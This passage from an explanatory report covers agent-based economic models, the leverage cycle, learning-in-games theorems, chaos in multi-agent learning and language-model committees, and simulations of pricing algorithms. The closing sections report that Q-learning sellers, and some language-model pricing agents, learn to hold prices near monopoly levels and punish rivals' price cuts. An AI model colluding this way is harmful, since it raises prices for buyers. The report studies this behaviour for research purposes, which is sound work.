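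Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, simulate this with only two agents. One is a bank, which represents all investors who target a level of leverage. The other is a fund that doesn't borrow and buys a risky asset when its price is below its fundamental value of 25. Each step covers a tenth of a year:

1. The bank updates its estimate of volatility, which is how much the price tends to move. It gives recent price changes more weight, with a memory of about two years.
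2. The bank sets its target leverage at roughly 0.075 divided by that estimate. It therefore borrows more in calm markets, as Basel II allows.
3. The bank pays dividends or raises capital to keep its equity near a fixed level, and works out how much it must buy or sell to reach its target leverage.
4. The fund moves money into the asset if the price is below 25 and out of it if the price is above 25. Random shocks can also affect its demand, but the modeller can switch them off.
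5. The program finds the price at which the bank and the fund together want exactly the amount of the asset that exists.

When the bank is tiny and there are no outside shocks, the price settles at 25. When the bank is large, the price repeatedly climbs slowly and then crashes, even without outside shocks. Each cycle takes about 15 years.

After a crash, the price moves slowly and the bank's volatility estimate falls as the crash recedes into the past. The bank borrows more and buys, which raises the price. This makes the market fragile, because a bank with high leverage reacts strongly to small changes in volatility. If its estimate rises from 0.5% to 1%, its target leverage drops from about 15 to 7.5, whereas a rise from 2.5% to 3% lowers the target only from 3 to 2.5. Eventually a small increase in volatility forces the bank to sell, and its sales increase volatility further. The crash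 ends when the price is low enough for the fund to buy heavily.

These cycles are chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically drift apart, although prices stay within limits. No two cycles are exactly alike. The fixed point is a price of 25 under all settings, but the settings determine whether the market settles there.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the bank relative to the fund | The price settles if the bank is small and cycles chaotically if it is large |
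| The bank's appetite for risk (the 0.075 above) | A higher value usually means more leverage. Above a critical leverage the price cycles, and well above it the price can go to zero or infinity |
| Speed at which the bank moves to its target | The faster the bank adjusts, the lower the critical leverage |
| How steeply the target falls when volatility rises | No effect on the critical leverage without shocks. With shocks, a steep rule makes the market unstable at lower leverage |

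According to Farmer, the change is abrupt. A slightly larger bank can turn a calm market into one with full-sized crashes. Aymanns and colleagues calculated the critical leverage without simulation, by checking whether a small deviation from the fixed point grows or shrinks, which in the cobweb market depends on s. But they needed the adjustment rules for this calculation, and they had to run the model to find out what happens once the fixed point is unstable.

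Regulators could use such results. Aymanns and colleagues find that a rule like Basel II works best when the bank is small, leverage is low and outside shocks are strong. When the bank is large or leverage is high, keeping leverage roughly constant works better. Slowing the bank's adjustment helps a great deal. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014), about an earlier version of the model, reports that a low enough fixed limit on leverage also curbs the cycles. *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (2013) likewise reports that sensible-looking limits can make crashes bigger, but it attributes the cycle to differences between optimistic and pessimistic investors, whereas Farmer's model produces the cycle without those differences.

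At a presentation of the model, an economist from the Bank for International Settlements objected that the cycles would never occur if the bank had rational expectations. Farmer accepts this but doubts that typical investors understood what was coming before 2008. Defenders of equilibrium analysis would still ask why nobody profits from such a predictable pattern. One reason is that the bank's risk rule stops it from buying when the asset is cheapest, because volatility is highest then. The fund does buy, but it doesn't borrow and can't always prevent the crash.

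It is harder to say whether the model explains the crisis of 2008. Farmer writes that sensible parameters, chosen in advance, give a cycle of about ten years, similar to the build-up to the crisis, but the original paper describes a less independent test. Although the two-year memory comes from banking practice, Aymanns and colleagues chose the bank's size and risk appetite so that the cycle would last about ten years and the price would roughly halve in a crash. Even so, the bank's leverage was about 6, when about 20 is typical. They call this a clear weakness and say they can't prove their explanation of the crisis. The model does show that banks can cause crashes by managing risk prudently.

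### The forecasting record

Other simulations have faced real data. Farmer helped to build the three that follow and is the source for how well they did.

The most accurate forecast is for the UK economy during the Covid pandemic. Farmer's team predicted that GDP would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter of 2020, and the measured fall was 22.1%. The team recorded its predictions on 8 May, before anyone knew the true figures.

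The model follows each industry day by day. An industry produces less if it lacks workers, customers or an essential input, and its suppliers and customers then have to cut back too. The team asked industry experts to judge which inputs were essential. A steel plant can't run without iron or energy, for example, but it can manage for two months without the restaurant company that runs its canteen. Farmer says this distinction was essential to the forecast's accuracy.

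Farmer concedes that in a sense the model isn't agent-based, because "there are no agents making decisions". It also has no prices or markets. The forecast is good evidence that economists can predict a sudden disruption by simulating it step by step without assuming equilibrium, but no evidence that they can predict a market by giving its participants rules. It is also a single forecast, made more than a month into the quarter, when the lockdown was already in force.

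The agents in the Washington, D.C. housing model are 10,000 to 100,000 simulated households, which expect recent price trends to continue for a while and decide whether to rent or buy. Sellers set and cut their prices by the rule described earlier, so the market doesn't have to clear. At times during the real bubble there were more than ten times as many buyers as sellers, and after it burst the reverse was true.

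The modellers simulated the market from 1997 to 2010 and compared nine features of the simulated market with historical data. The simulation reproduced the bubble, but prices peaked too early and somewhat too high. The simulated home ownership rate was around 60%, below the actual rate of 65% to 70%.

Farmer calls the last value "in a sense, a 13-year-ahead prediction", but nobody could have made it in 1997 because the modellers supplied the actual interest rates, lending standards and population movements for each year. The result shows that the households' rules produce roughly the right prices under those conditions, which is an achievement but easier than forecasting.

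The model is probably more useful for studying what caused the bubble. When the modellers kept interest rates at their high initial level, the bubble was smaller. When they kept lending standards as they were in 1997, it almost disappeared. They concluded that looser lending was the main cause. The Lucas critique applies to this conclusion, because the simulation keeps households' decision rules the same under stricter lending. The Bank of England has since used a simplified version of the model to advise on lending policy.

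The newest models simulate whole economies, with households, firms, banks and a government. Farmer describes their predictions as comparable to those of the best standard macroeconomic models, but gives no error figures for either. When Farmer wrote, a careful comparison covering many countries was still under way, and it was not yet known whether the simulations could do better. The Bank of Canada already uses such a model alongside its conventional ones.

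This is a short list after 60 years of work. In *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021) add a successful forecasting model of the corporate bond market, but they say financial modellers have mostly used simulations for qualitative insight. Farmer blames a lack of resources. He says good quantitative models need large teams and a lot of data, and economists won't fund such models until they have seen some succeed.

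### The wilderness of possible rules

The main objection to agent-based simulation is that a model with enough free parameters can fit anything. Assuming that agents optimise usually leaves one way to model their behaviour, but dropping that assumption allows countless others, which economists have long called a "wilderness".

The cobweb market shows how serious this is. The cautious sellers in the earlier table, who respond strongly (s = 1.5) but move their forecast only halfway towards the latest price each period, produced prices of 38.5, 40.4, 39.9 and 40.0. Now take sellers who respond weakly (s = 0.25) and expect the last price to repeat, in a market where the price is 50, rather than 100, minus the quantity on sale. If this market also starts at 38.5, every later price is the same as in the first. A modeller who has only the prices can't tell which model is right. But the tax of 10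 per unit discussed earlier would raise the equilibrium price by 6 in the first market and by only 2 in the second.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a blog post by an economist who spent a decade publishing such models, makes the objection from experience. Modellers often make more choices than they can test, and the post gives the Santa Fe market as an example. The blogger reviewed at least 100 agent-based papers in five years and wasn't sure that any of them were good. Many described their results at length and barely explained their rules or code. (A more hopeful sequel, Economist Writing Every Day's *Part II* (2025), argues that the method could still catch on, but calls its own case far more speculative.)

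Modellers can reply that data on individual participants remove much of the freedom. In the cobweb example, sales are enough to tell the two markets apart, since one sells about 60 units and the other 10. The Washington team used data on participants to set households' budgets from the census and sellers' behaviour from property listings, and didn't adjust these numbers to make the simulated bubble fit. This greatly weakens the charge that they could have fitted anything. But setting the numbers this way took more work than building the model, and the team had no good data on rents.

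Farmer adds that standard macroeconomic models have the same problem. A well-known one has at least 40 or 50 free parameters, and there are only about 300 quarters of data since the Second World War. One of Farmer's students compressed the usual data series into about 500 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. This is a fair point against macroeconomists who use such models, but it doesn't help the case for a simulation that has even more parameters and uses the same data.

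When data on individuals are missing, modellers can estimate parameters from the market as a whole. In the simulated method of moments, they choose some statistics of the real market, such as how widely prices swing, and search for the parameters that make the simulation match them. In Bayesian estimation, they start with a range of plausible values for each parameter and give more weight to those that fit the data better. If the range hardly narrows, the data contain little information about that parameter. Steinbacher and colleagues warn that this easily happens in models with many parameters, and recommend estimation partly because it shows which parameters don't matter.

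Bayesian estimation would reveal the problem in the cobweb example, provided the modeller had allowed for both kinds of seller. But no estimation method will produce a rule the modeller hasn't thought of. Some modellers now hope that language models can supply more realistic behaviour. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Agent based models move into the economic mainstream*, the economist Valentina Semenova says language models allow simulated agents to adapt fluidly to context. Modellers would have to check that a language model behaves like the people it replaces.

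The best protection is to predict data that were not used to build the model. The Covid model passed such a test, but it has no decision rules. The Washington model passed a weaker test, because it used so much information about the years it simulated. Neither the Santa Fe market nor the leverage-cycle model has made a forecast that could have proved wrong. Both can show what is possible, but they are weak evidence about what happened in any real market.

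Modellers also have better evidence about behaviour in some markets than in others. Estate agents' records show how people cut the price of an unsold house, and banking regulations set out how a bank must limit its risk. A modeller who copies these rules makes far fewer arbitrary choices than the Santa Fe team, who had no record of traders' reasoning and had to invent it.

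## When learning agents reach an equilibrium and when they do not

Bichler and colleagues cite evidence that firms widely use a family of published learning algorithms to set prices and bid for advertising space. Mathematicians have proved theorems that identify markets in which such algorithms reach an equilibrium and others in which they may not. These results settle part of the dispute between equilibrium analysis and simulation.

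### Learning without regret

Most of these theorems are about regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by taking the best single action in every round. After T rounds, regret is

R(T) = max over a of [u₁(a) + … + u_T(a)] − [u₁(a₁) + … + u_T(a_T)],

where a_t is the action the agent took in round t, and u_t(a) is what action a would have earned in that round. Suppose a seller could charge a high price or a low one on each of four days. The high price would have earned 6, 0, 6 and 6, and the low price 4 every day. The seller charged the high price for two days and then the low price for two, and earned 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 14. Charging the high price throughout would have earned 18, so the seller's regret is 4, or 1 per day. The comparison assumes that everyone else would have behaved in the same way.

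A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, R(T)/T, goes to zero whatever the other agents do. Always choosing the action with the best record so far doesn't achieve this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that no algorithm can do so without randomness, because an opponent who predicts its choice can make that choice earn nothing and every other action earn 1. No-regret algorithms therefore choose at random but favour actions that have done well. With k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, one standard algorithm keeps average regret below 2h√(ln k / T). For 15 possible prices and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 3.3% of the highest possible payoff.

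That guarantee applies to a program that can see what every price would have earned. Pricing programs usually can't, so they must sometimes try other prices to learn about them. The best-known algorithm for this case, Exp3, has a limit of 2.63h√(k ln k / n), which is about 17% in the same example. Lowering this limit to 3.3% takes about 260,000 rounds, which is six months for a program that changes its price every minute and about 700 years for one that changes it daily. These are worst-case figures, and a program may learn much faster in an orderly market.

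### High prices without regret

Hartline shows that agents have no regret exactly when the record of their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This kind of equilibrium can be described using a mediator who picks a round from the record at random and tells each agent to repeat its action from that round. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would earn more on average by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed action. Agents with no regret need not be at a Nash equilibrium, because many other patterns of play also meet this condition. The condition applies only to the record as a whole, so the agents can keep changing their actions forever.

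*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) shows how much this permits with an example in which two sellers have no costs and every buyer buys from one of them. A seller who charges p when the other charges r gets a share 1/(1 + e^(p − r)) of the buyers. At the Nash equilibrium, both charge 2 and each earns 1. Now suppose both charge 10 in 1,000 of every 1,010 rounds and 1,000 in the other ten.

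| What one seller does while the other keeps to the pattern | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the pattern | 9.90 |
| Always charges 993, just under the rare high price | 9.82 |
| Always charges 8, just under the usual price | 7.06 |
| Always charges 2, the Nash price | 2.00 |

Neither seller has regret, although the usual price is five times the Nash price. The pattern persists because no single price can undercut both 10 and 1,000. Nisan and Zerah prove that prices in such a pattern can be arbitrarily high.

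Real no-regret sellers will not necessarily charge such prices. The buyers in this example never leave without buying, and the theorem shows only that some no-regret algorithms could produce the pattern. When Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret algorithms for a million rounds in a market where buyers could refuse to buy, prices settled at the Nash equilibrium. The form of demand also matters. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that if demand falls linearly as prices rise, the coarse correlated equilibria contain only prices near the Nash price. This does not hold if the cheapest seller gets all the customers.

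Requiring agents to have no swap regret is a stricter test, and it rules out the pattern in the table. Swap regret measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used the first. In the table, a seller could charge 8 whenever the pattern has it charge 10, and earn about 7 rather than 5. Hartline describes a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Nisan and Zerah prove that if two sellers with no swap regret compete in a market of this type, with prices on a grid with gaps of ε, they spend almost all their time within 2ε of the Nash price.

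To reach the Nash price, the sellers need only avoid any price that some other price has beaten in nearly every round. The highest prices always lose to somewhat lower ones, so both sellers drop them. The next-highest prices then always lose, and so on down to the Nash price. Many standard algorithms meet this condition. Programs that give up profit now to earn more later don't, and some of these learn to keep prices high in simulations.

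### Markets in which learning converges

Bichler and colleagues survey conditions under which learning agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Three of them cover well-known market models.

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential game | A single function rises whenever any agent changes its own action and earns more | Sellers choose quantities, and the price falls in a straight line as the total rises |
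| Strategic complements | When one agent raises its action, the others gain more from raising theirs | Sellers of similar products choose prices, and demand is linear |
| Variationally stable equilibrium | If every agent moves in the direction that raises its own earnings, the moves taken together point towards the equilibrium | Sellers choose quantities, the price is linear, and each extra unit costs at least as much as the last |

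Strategic complements are the easiest case to work through by hand. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 100 units minus twice its own price plus the other shop's price. Each shop's best reply is then a quarter of the sum of 100 and the other shop's price. If both start at 60 and keep switching to their best replies, their prices fall to 40, then 35, then 33.75, approaching the equilibrium at 33.3.

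Variational stability has a formula. Write g for an agent's gradient, which is how fast its earnings rise as it increases its action. An equilibrium is variationally stable if

sum over agents of g × (action − equilibrium action) < 0

at every nearby point other than the equilibrium itself. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, prove that a widely used type of no-regret learning then works even if agents can only estimate their gradients with random errors. If the inequality holds everywhere, the agents reach the equilibrium with probability 1. If it holds only near the equilibrium, they reach it with high probability from nearby starting points. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) lists quantity competition and Kelly auctions, in which bidders share something like bandwidth in proportion to their bids, among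 the games with this kind of stability.

The market with four sellers from the start of this report is one of them. At equilibrium each seller brings 20 units, and each seller's gradient is 100 minus the total quantity minus its own. If all four bring 24 units, every gradient is 100 − 96 − 24 = −20, so they all want to cut back. If each changes its quantity by a tenth of its gradient, they go from 24 to 22, then 21, then 20.5, and the error (the difference from 20) halves every time. But if each changes its quantity by half of its gradient, which takes it to its best reply, they go from 24 to 14, then 29, then 6.5. The error is multiplied by −1.5 each time, as in the cobweb market that diverged.

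Learning can fail even in a market with all the right properties if agents react too strongly. A formula from Bichler and colleagues guarantees convergence in this market if each step is less than 0.08 times the gradient. This bound is conservative, since the actual limit is 0.4 with four sellers and lower with more.

Many algorithms need a finite list of actions, which can also remove the convergence guarantee. Bichler and colleagues describe two firms whose only equilibrium is to supply 2/3 each, at a price of 0.33. If the firms can only supply multiples of 1/7, there are three equilibria, and in each of them at least one firm could switch to another quantity without losing profit, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. The practical harm here is probably small, because the price is either 0.29 or 0.36 in all three. However, first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and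 pays its bid, can lack monotonicity, one of the theorems' usual conditions, even in simple cases.

No theorem can guarantee that learning agents reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that in some games no learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium if each agent's rule ignores the others' payoffs. Sellers' rules normally meet this condition because sellers don't know their rivals' costs. Hartline adds that, under standard assumptions in computer science, even a central computer given all the payoffs can't find a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time in the worst case.

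### Two agents that spiral away

Suppose a chain store and a small shop each promote one of two products every day. The chain gains if both promote the same product, the small shop gains if they promote different ones, and one side's gain is the other's loss. At the only equilibrium, each picks a product by tossing a fair coin. Let x be how far the chain's probability of promoting the first product is above one half, and y the same for the small shop. The chain's earnings are then proportional to xy and the small shop's to −xy.

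The chain earns more by raising x if y is positive, and the small shop earns more by lowering y if x is positive. If each takes steps of 0.1 in proportion to its gradient, the new values are

x' = x + 0.1y and y' = y − 0.1x.

Square both and add them. The terms with xy cancel, which leaves

x'² + y'² = 1.01 × (x² + y²).

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by 1% a step, and after 100 steps the distance is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, times its starting value. Each shop moves in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other stood still, but both are moving, so they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and drift outwards. This is the game of Matching Pennies, in which Bichler and colleagues find the same spiral.

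There are several ways to change the result, but most of them don't produce convergence.

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so x and y stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Shops that start 0.1 away from equilibrium reach these limits after about 320 steps. The spiral then stops growing, but the probabilities keep circling.

Smaller steps slow the shops' movement away from the equilibrium, but however small the steps are, the shops never get closer to it. With steps of 0.01, the squared distance grows by only 0.01% a step. After 1,000 of these steps, the distance is 5% larger, compared with 64% after 100 of the larger steps, which add up to the same amount of movement.

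**Averaging.** If the shops start 0.1 away, after 300 steps they are about 0.44 away, but the average of y over those steps is within 0.02 of zero. This is an example of a general result. In games where two agents have exactly opposed interests, Hartline notes, coarse correlated equilibria and Nash equilibria coincide, so no-regret agents approach the equilibrium on average. (Gradient learners have no regret here if their probabilities are bounded and their steps shrink suitably over time.)

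Suppose each shop also forgets 1% of its lean towards one product at every step, so that x' = 0.99x + 0.1y and y' = 0.99y − 0.1x. Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the shops spiral inwards. Forgetting works so well here because a shop that remembers nothing chooses each product with equal probability, which happens to be the equilibrium of this game.

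Averaging is the weakest of these remedies for predicting a market. If a price alternates between 20 and 60, its average of 40 may match the theory perfectly even though no customer ever pays 40.

Other games have the same problem. According to Bichler and colleagues, a Nash equilibrium reliably attracts a broad class of no-regret learners only if it is strict, meaning that any agent that changed its action would do worse. Equilibria in which agents must randomise are never strict. Even a strict equilibrium may not attract agents from every starting point. Bichler and colleagues construct a game with a single strict equilibrium that gradient learners never reach from some starting points.

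### Games with random payoffs

The theorems don't establish how common such failures are. Researchers can estimate this by generating games at random, letting agents learn to play them, and counting how often the agents settle. Farmer co-authored the three main studies that do this.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random and then held them fixed while the players learned. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it as follows:

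new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the move would have earned.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The number α is the rate of forgetting. At 1, only the latest round counts, and at 0, the player forgets nothing. The number β measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Galla and Farmer also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At −1, whatever one player wins the other loses, and at 0 their payoffs are unrelated.

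Play settled down when the correlation was close to −1 and memory was short. It was usually chaotic when payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. In chaotic games, a player could ignore a move for a very long time and then suddenly use it often. Total payoffs went through calm and turbulent periods, as financial markets do. Galla and Farmer note that the values of α and β that best fit people in laboratory experiments are near or inside the chaotic region, though those experiments used much smaller games.

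Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Simulation soon becomes impossible as players are added, because a game with ten players and ten moves per player has 100 billion payoffs. They simulated games with up to five players and used methods from statistical physics to solve the limit of very many moves. In that limit, with p players and unrelated payoffs, play settles at a single fixed point only if α/β is above √(e × (p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table follows from their solution.

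| Players | Smallest α/β at which play settles | How much more often players then choose a move one standard deviation better than the typical move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 16.4 | 1.1 times |

The unstable region grows without limit as players are added, so for any given α and β, play fails to settle once there are enough players. The table also shows that settling is different from reaching a Nash equilibrium. With 100 players, play settles only if they barely respond to what they earn, whereas at a Nash equilibrium nobody uses a move that earns less than another. Economists who find that a simulated market has converged should therefore check whether the agents are close to their best replies.

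These results are for payoffs with zero or negative correlation, and the derivation doesn't work for positive correlation. In simulations with positive correlation and long memory, players usually settled at one of many fixed points, depending on where they started. With long memory, then, players with conflicting interests may never settle, and the payoffs alone may not be enough to predict where players with common interests will settle.

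*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) qualifies the finding about the number of players. It finds that when players interact only with their neighbours in a network, stability depends on how connected the network is, not on the total number of players. If ten thousand cafés each compete with three others, the number that matters for stability may be closer to four than to ten thousand.

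### Cycles of best replies

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoffs that predicts when learning fails to reach equilibrium. Suppose two players take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. Eventually they either repeat a cycle or reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. Pangallo and colleagues divided the number of moves per player that belong to cycles by that same number plus the number of equilibria. This ratio is 2/3 in a game with one equilibrium and one cycle in which each player uses two moves.

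They then generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each. The rules ranged from simple reinforcement learning to one in which players try to anticipate their opponent. The share of cycles predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with an R-squared above 0.75 in every case (1 would be a perfect prediction). This is impressive for a measure that involves no learning, but it predicts averages over many games. In any particular game, the rules often give different results, and when they fail to converge they don't usually follow the best-reply cycle.

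Cycles are very common in random games. If payoffs are unrelated and each player has 30 moves, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no equilibrium of this kind. If payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle, even with only 10 moves per player.

Pangallo and colleagues find that competition makes convergence less likely, whereas Galla and Farmer found the most stable play in the most competitive games. Step size probably explains much of this difference, because Galla and Farmer's players change their behaviour slowly and Pangallo and colleagues' players change it much faster. Step size has the same effect on the two shops. Forgetting 1% per step brings them to equilibrium if their steps are 0.1, but with steps of 0.2 their squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 0.9801 + 0.04 = 1.0201 at each step, so they spiral outwards again.

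### From random games to markets

Sanders and colleagues suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players, and that economists may need agent-based models to study such games. Does this apply to markets?

In a random game, the payoffs of neighbouring actions are unrelated. Charging 10.01 could earn a large profit where charging 10.00 earns nothing, and the reverse could be true if a rival changed its price by a cent. In most markets, profits change gradually with prices, and a seller's profit usually depends on its rivals only through the market price or the total quantity. The convergence theorems rely on these regularities.

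Suppose two sellers with no costs take turns choosing how much to sell in a market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity on sale. If one offers nothing, the other's best reply is 50 units. The first then replies with 25, the second with 37.5 and the first with 31.25, and they converge on the equilibrium of 33.3 each. They would converge from any starting point, and letting them choose from thousands of quantities instead of 30 would only make the result more precise. In random games, however, having more moves makes players more likely to cycle through the same moves without settling.

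Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and compare their work with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in the 1970s that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Because real ecosystems have lasted a long time, ecologists concluded that they must be unusual, and have been trying to explain how ever since. Markets may be unusual in the same way, but Pangallo and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this in general and that it would need an explanation if true. The theorems already provide an explanation for quantity competition and for price competition with smooth demand. The random-game studies are therefore weak evidence about these markets, but better evidence about situations in which agents choose among many unrelated strategies, such as trading thousands of different assets.

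Some real markets seem prone to instability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) cites work by Paes Leme et al. on software that bids in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In standard theory, each bidder should bid what the item is worth to it, but bidding programs that adjust to one another can fail to settle on those bids. The report also warns that a small change, such as a few new agents or a different rate of exploration, can abruptly alter which outcomes are stable.

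The convergence theorems also have a weakness, because they assume the same game is played over and over. Bichler and colleagues argue that if learning works in an unchanging market, cycles are less of a concern in real markets. That seems too optimistic for slow learners, since a program that needs 260,000 rounds to learn a good price will never find it if costs and tastes change every few thousand rounds.

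### Signs of chaos in language models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports no known cases of chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of early 2025. This was only mildly reassuring because, according to the report, most research on such dynamics had used small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. Evidence published in 2026 comes closer to showing chaos in language models, though not in markets.

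Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language-model agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose one of three options. In runs on their own computers, they removed all randomness, so exact reruns were identical. When they reworded the question slightly without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. Decisions often changed less when the agents judged the question once and separately, so discussion seems to have magnified the differences.

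Commercial models behaved similarly even when the question stayed the same and the temperature was 0, a setting at which many users expect repeatable answers. For one question, the distance between runs grew by about 2% a round when the five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles, and by about 10% when they used different models. Over 17 rounds, the distance grows by roughly half at the lower rate and fivefold at the higher one. Letting the agents see 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios tested. Sanders and colleagues also found that shorter memory is stabilising, although their players learn from payoffs, unlike these committees. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved mathematical chaos.

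Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make a more limited claim in a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They slightly disturbed the internal calculations of a small model while it was choosing its next word. The text changed within ten words or word fragments in 11.8% of trials when the model's two best candidates were nearly tied, and in none when one candidate was far ahead. They continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end, and the committee's preferences or decision changed in four of them. They did not test whether a committee magnifies such disturbances more than a single model would.

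*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) measures chaos in a model with only half a billion parameters whose output feeds back into it. In one run, tiny differences grew by about 9.5% per step on average, even though the most likely words repeated the same seven-step cycle throughout, so the text alone would have looked perfectly regular. However, the study tested a single small model in an artificial loop, with no other agents and no trading.

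Experiments on language models in games and markets mostly report the outcomes the agents reach. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that the regret of earlier models often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for no-regret algorithms. Low regret would still allow many outcomes, and the market results vary. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language-model traders don't always reach the competitive equilibrium and converge less well than people do. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some groups of pricing agents settle at the Nash equilibrium and others charge close to the monopoly price, depending on how the researchers set them up.

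## What simulations of pricing algorithms found

Two sellers that set their prices by software are the best-studied market of learning agents. Most of the studies use the same simple market. Each unit costs 1 to produce. If one seller charges p and the other charges r, the first seller's share of the potential buyers is

e^(4(2 − p)) / [e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1],

where the final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. With 100 potential buyers, this gives the following prices and profits.

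| | Price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium if the sellers meet once | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.93 | 33.7 |
| Best reply to a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 41.2 |

Each seller has a reason to undercut the monopoly price if the sellers meet only once, but may not if they meet every day. Suppose each charges 1.93 until the other undercuts, and 1.47 from then on. A seller that undercuts gains about 7 once and then loses about 11 in every later period. Undercutting is worthwhile only if the seller values next period's profit at less than about 40% of the same profit now.

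The folk theorem generalises this by showing that a repeated game has a wide range of equilibrium outcomes if players are patient enough. Equilibrium analysis therefore allowed for high prices (those above the one-shot Nash price) but couldn't predict whether sellers would reach them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* calls repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory".

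### Q-learning with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a common type of software to find out which outcome it reaches. Their sellers use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation.

The programs choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. The situation, or state, is the pair of prices from the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The table has a cell for every price in every state, 3,375 in all. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and in future, from charging that price in that state. Every period runs as follows:

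1. Each program looks up the row for the current state.
2. With probability ε, it picks a price at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in the row. The probability ε starts at 1 and shrinks. In the main experiment it is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.
3. Buyers respond to the two prices, and each program observes its own profit and the new state.
4. Each program updates the one cell it has just used:

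new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the new state].

Here, s is the old state and a is the price the program chose. The learning rate α determines how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the cell holds 580, the program earns 30, and the highest value in the new state's row is 600. The new value is 0.85 × 580 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 600) = 583.

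The program starts with no knowledge of demand or of how its rival behaves. A Q-learning program learning alone has been proven to find the best policy under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that its environment doesn't change. Here, each program's environment includes another program that is also learning, so nobody could predict which policies the two would learn, or whether they would settle on any.

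To compare outcomes, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn what they would at the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and 1 if together they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. In the market above, sellers that earn 32 each have a profit gain of 9.7/11.4, or about 85%.

### High prices and forced price cuts

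That is also the average profit gain in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% throughout. Nearly all sessions settled, although this took 850,000 periods on average at the middle settings. With three sellers the gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%. (It suffered most when one seller kept entering and leaving at random.)

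Two checks, both in settings where theory predicts low prices, suggested that the programs' high prices were more than a learning error. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, earned little more than the Nash profit. Programs that gave much less weight to future profit (δ = 0.35) had a profit gain of only 16%, some of which was due to the coarse list of prices.

Calvano and colleagues then tested directly whether the programs punished price cuts. They stopped the learning, forced one seller to cut its price to the best reply for one period, and then let both programs follow the strategies they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and the two usually returned to 1.78 within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the seller 3% to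 4% of its discounted profits on average. In about half of the sessions, each program was playing a best reply to the other at the prices they had settled on. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, which they define as keeping prices high through rewards and punishments.

### Whether the punishment deters anyone

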